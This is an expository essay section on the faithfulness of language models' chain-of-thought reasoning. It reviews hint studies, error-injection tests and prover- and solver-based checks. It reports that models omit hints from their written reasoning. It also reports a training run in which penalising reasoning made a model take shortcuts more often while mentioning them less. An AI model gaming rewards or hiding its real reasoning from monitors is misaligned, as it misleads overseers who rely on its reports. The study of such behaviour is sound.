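Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model might answer "yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". The two answers can't both be right, so at least one of the arguments for them is unsound. A general tendency to answer "yes" seems more likely to have caused both answers than the opposing reasons the model wrote.

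In a few cases researchers have traced the calculation inside the network. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. In the written steps, the answer 4 followed from a cosine of 0.8. Inside the network, the calculation had started from 4 and arrived at 0.8 as the value that would lead to it. The formula works in both directions, as with the flagpole and its shadow, and the written steps reversed the direction of the actual calculation.

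People often rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about them from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving a hint out of the written reasoning doesn't show the rest of it is unfaithful. A network does many calculations at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out. The reasoning may be incomplete but still correct about what it includes.

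The researchers tested this with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". At least 80 per cent of the hint-driven answers from three small language models came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint, though the automated judge that checked for mentions was unreliable. The researchers then generated many chains of thought for each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent, but for the other two models it stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was a mark next to an option or a line of metadata, generating more chains hardly raised the chance that any of them would mention it.

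Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written steps. Let x be the question and c the reasoning that the language model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the reasoning written for that. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out and swapping in the reasoning that it led to. In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 at first, 0.3 with only the hint added, and 0.5 with only the reasoning swapped. The direct effect is then 0.2 and the indirect effect 0.4, so the reasoning influences the answer more than the hint itself does.

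In all the main tests with the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The written steps therefore helped produce the answer, but they leave out why the language model took those steps and not others. The reader is like someone given an incomplete derivation who doesn't know that a premise has been left out.

### What happens when training penalises the text

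A developer might try to stop a language model from cheating by penalising any reasoning that mentions cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did something like this by accident. During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

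Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the language model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

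In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the number of mentions stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product. Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its language models write in their reasoning. A record of steps is useful only if pressure to make it look good doesn't change its contents. A solver's log doesn't have this problem, because a checker rejects a log that omits a necessary step.

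### When a task forces the steps into the text

Barez and colleagues discuss one reply to the hint studies, which is that the questions are often easy enough to answer without writing anything down. An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces. If a task needs a longer series of steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation, as it is for a person doing long division on paper.

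Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on questions that a language model had answered correctly. They introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. If the model carries the error through to a wrong answer, the answer depends on the text. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B on school mathematics, general knowledge, and harder reasoning puzzles.

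| Questions | Answered correctly without planted errors | Error carried through | Error openly corrected | Error ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| Harder reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

The harder the questions were for the language model, the more often it carried the error through. The last two columns are less reliable, because the split between them changed greatly with the instructions Jia and Mu gave the language model that sorted the results.

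Jia and Mu also used different kinds of error. They changed numbers and operations in school mathematics but inserted false statements in the other two sets, so they ran further tests with matching errors. False statements in school mathematics carried through only 6.5 per cent of the time, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic carried through 64.5 per cent of the time. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. The kind of error still seems to matter, though, since false statements in the harder arithmetic carried through less than a quarter of the time.

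A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern. A third, trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, carried fewer errors through at every level of difficulty. All three are small by 2026 standards.

When an error in the written reasoning carries through to the answer, that is good evidence that the answer depends on the text. It is harder to interpret an error that doesn't carry through, because a careful person would also notice and correct a wrong number in their notes. Angdembay and colleagues found a related problem with a test that deletes steps and measures how much the answer's probability changes. Reasoning that led to right answers and that annotators judged faithful got the lowest faithfulness scores. The researchers suggest that a language model that has really solved a problem can fill in the missing step.

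Even when a model needs the extra text to solve a task, what the text says may not matter. Barez and colleagues cite work by Jacob Pfau and colleagues, who trained language models to solve some problems by writing filler such as rows of dots. The filler let the network do more calculation but contained no reasoning that a person could read. In other experiments, training on corrupted reasoning steps worked about as well as training on correct ones.

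The argument from hard tasks also depends on how developers build language models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. Recurrent depth generally means running the same layers of a network several times before it produces a word. A network that can do this depends less on writing down its intermediate results.

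### Translating the steps into logic

Checking whether each step follows requires only the text, so a prover can do it if someone first translates the text into logic. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) did this in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* for explanations of why one statement follows from another. A language model translates the premise, the explanation and the conclusion into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, and automatic provers look for a derivation. If they fail, the language model uses the failed step to revise the explanation, and the process repeats, up to ten times.

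In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation adds only that a man and a woman are at the park. The provers can't reach the conclusion because the knowledge base lacks the facts that men and women are people and that parks are outside, which a human reader supplies without noticing.

Quan and colleagues tried this on 100 problems from each of three collections. With DeepSeek-V3, the best of the four language models they used, the provers confirmed these shares of the explanations.

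| Collection | Confirmed at first | Confirmed after revision | Confirmed after revision by an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 41% | 95% | 69% |
| QASC (school science) | 17% | 90% | 38% |
| WorldTree (longer science explanations) | 7% | 73% | 31% |

Many of the explanations that failed had gaps that people fill from common knowledge, and others failed because of the translation, so the low shares confirmed at first don't mean that most of the explanations were bad. Before any revision, the earlier method confirmed only 25 per cent of the e-SNLI explanations, compared with 41 per cent for the new one, although both used the same language model.

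Quan and colleagues describe three kinds of translation error.

- **Syntax errors**, such as a missing bracket. Isabelle reports these, so they are fairly easy to fix.
- **Contradictions.** If the translated premises contradict each other, the provers will confirm any conclusion. To detect this, the program asks the provers to derive a plain falsehood. If they succeed, the premises need correcting.
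- **Wrong quantifiers**, as when a sentence about some animals becomes "all animals are mammals". The provers can use such a premise to derive the conclusion without any sign of trouble. The program has a language model compare the premises with what it knows about the world, but this check is not a proof.

The park example contains a subtler error. Its translation of the explanation states only that there is some man and some woman at some park, without identifying them as the couple on the bench. If we add that men are people and that whatever is at a park is outside, the conclusion follows from the explanation alone, so the provers would confirm it even if the premise about the bench were replaced with an unrelated one.

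The program rewrites the explanations until the conclusion can be derived from them. The revised explanations are logically better, but they don't record how anyone first reached the conclusion. If a language model had already answered the question, revising its explanation this way could make the steps valid but less faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Checking the logic of the steps doesn't show whether they produced the answer either. Angdembay and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B answers a mathematics question wrongly. When given a hint that points to the right option, the model never mentions the hint and writes a coherent derivation of that option, with no step that a prover would reject.

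They also tested whether the way steps build on one another helps identify unfaithful reasoning. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks an unfaithful chain of thought as more suspicious than a faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two measures of this structure scored 0.53 and 0.54. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.78 overall, but 0.68 when the answers were wrong.

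### Letting a solver compute the answer

The gap between the steps and the answer closes if the language model doesn't give the answer at all. In a method called Faithful CoT, which Young describes, Qing Lyu and colleagues have a language model translate a question into a program, for example in Python or in Datalog, a language of logical rules. Another program then runs it, and the result is the answer. For the triangle, the language model might write

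c = √(5² + 12²)

perimeter = 5 + 12 + c

and leave the calculation to Python. If someone changes the 12 to a 9, the answer changes in the way the formula requires. A hint in the question can affect the answer only by changing what the language model writes.

LangPro, a prover for ordinary English sentences, also computes its own answers. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) describes how it shows that "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly". It uses Beth's tableau method to look for a situation in which both sentences are true. The search splits into two branches. One requires something that hovers without flying, and the other requires the same things to be both many and few. Neither is possible, so the sentences contradict each other.

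The finished tableau accurately records how LangPro reached its verdict. On a standard test, 84 per cent of LangPro's verdicts are correct, about the same as for people, and 94 per cent of its proofs reach the correct relation. Abzianidze attributes many of the incorrect proofs to mistakes in the test's labels. When LangPro finds no proof of entailment or contradiction, however, there is no derivation of its verdict.

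These designs work only for questions that can be put into symbols, and Young notes that Faithful CoT therefore doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. They also don't guarantee that the answer is explained. A language model could work out the perimeter internally and write a program with the single line "perimeter = 30". Running the program would produce the answer, and the record of the run would be faithful, but it wouldn't explain why the perimeter is 30.

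Most formalisations contain more than that, but the solver's record still starts after the language model has made its choices. Suppose a shop's rules state that "members and students under 25 get a discount", and Ben is a 40-year-old member. The language model could write either of these rules.

1. Someone gets a discount if they are a member, or if they are a student and under 25.
2. Someone gets a discount if they are a member or a student, and they are under 25.

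A solver can derive that Ben gets a discount under the first rule but not under the second. Either way, its record is correct and describes exactly how it reached its answer. Neither record shows why the language model chose one reading over the other, because the solver's reasoning starts only after the symbols have been chosen, as it does when a network labels pictures. The model may have picked the more common reading of such sentences, or the one that fit Ben's remark that he expected a discount.

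If we asked the language model to explain its choice, its reply would be another piece of written reasoning, and we would have the same doubts about whether it is faithful. A solver given both rules can instead search for a case in which they disagree and return one, such as a 40-year-old member. The shop's owner can then decide which rule is right without knowing why the language model wrote the one it did.
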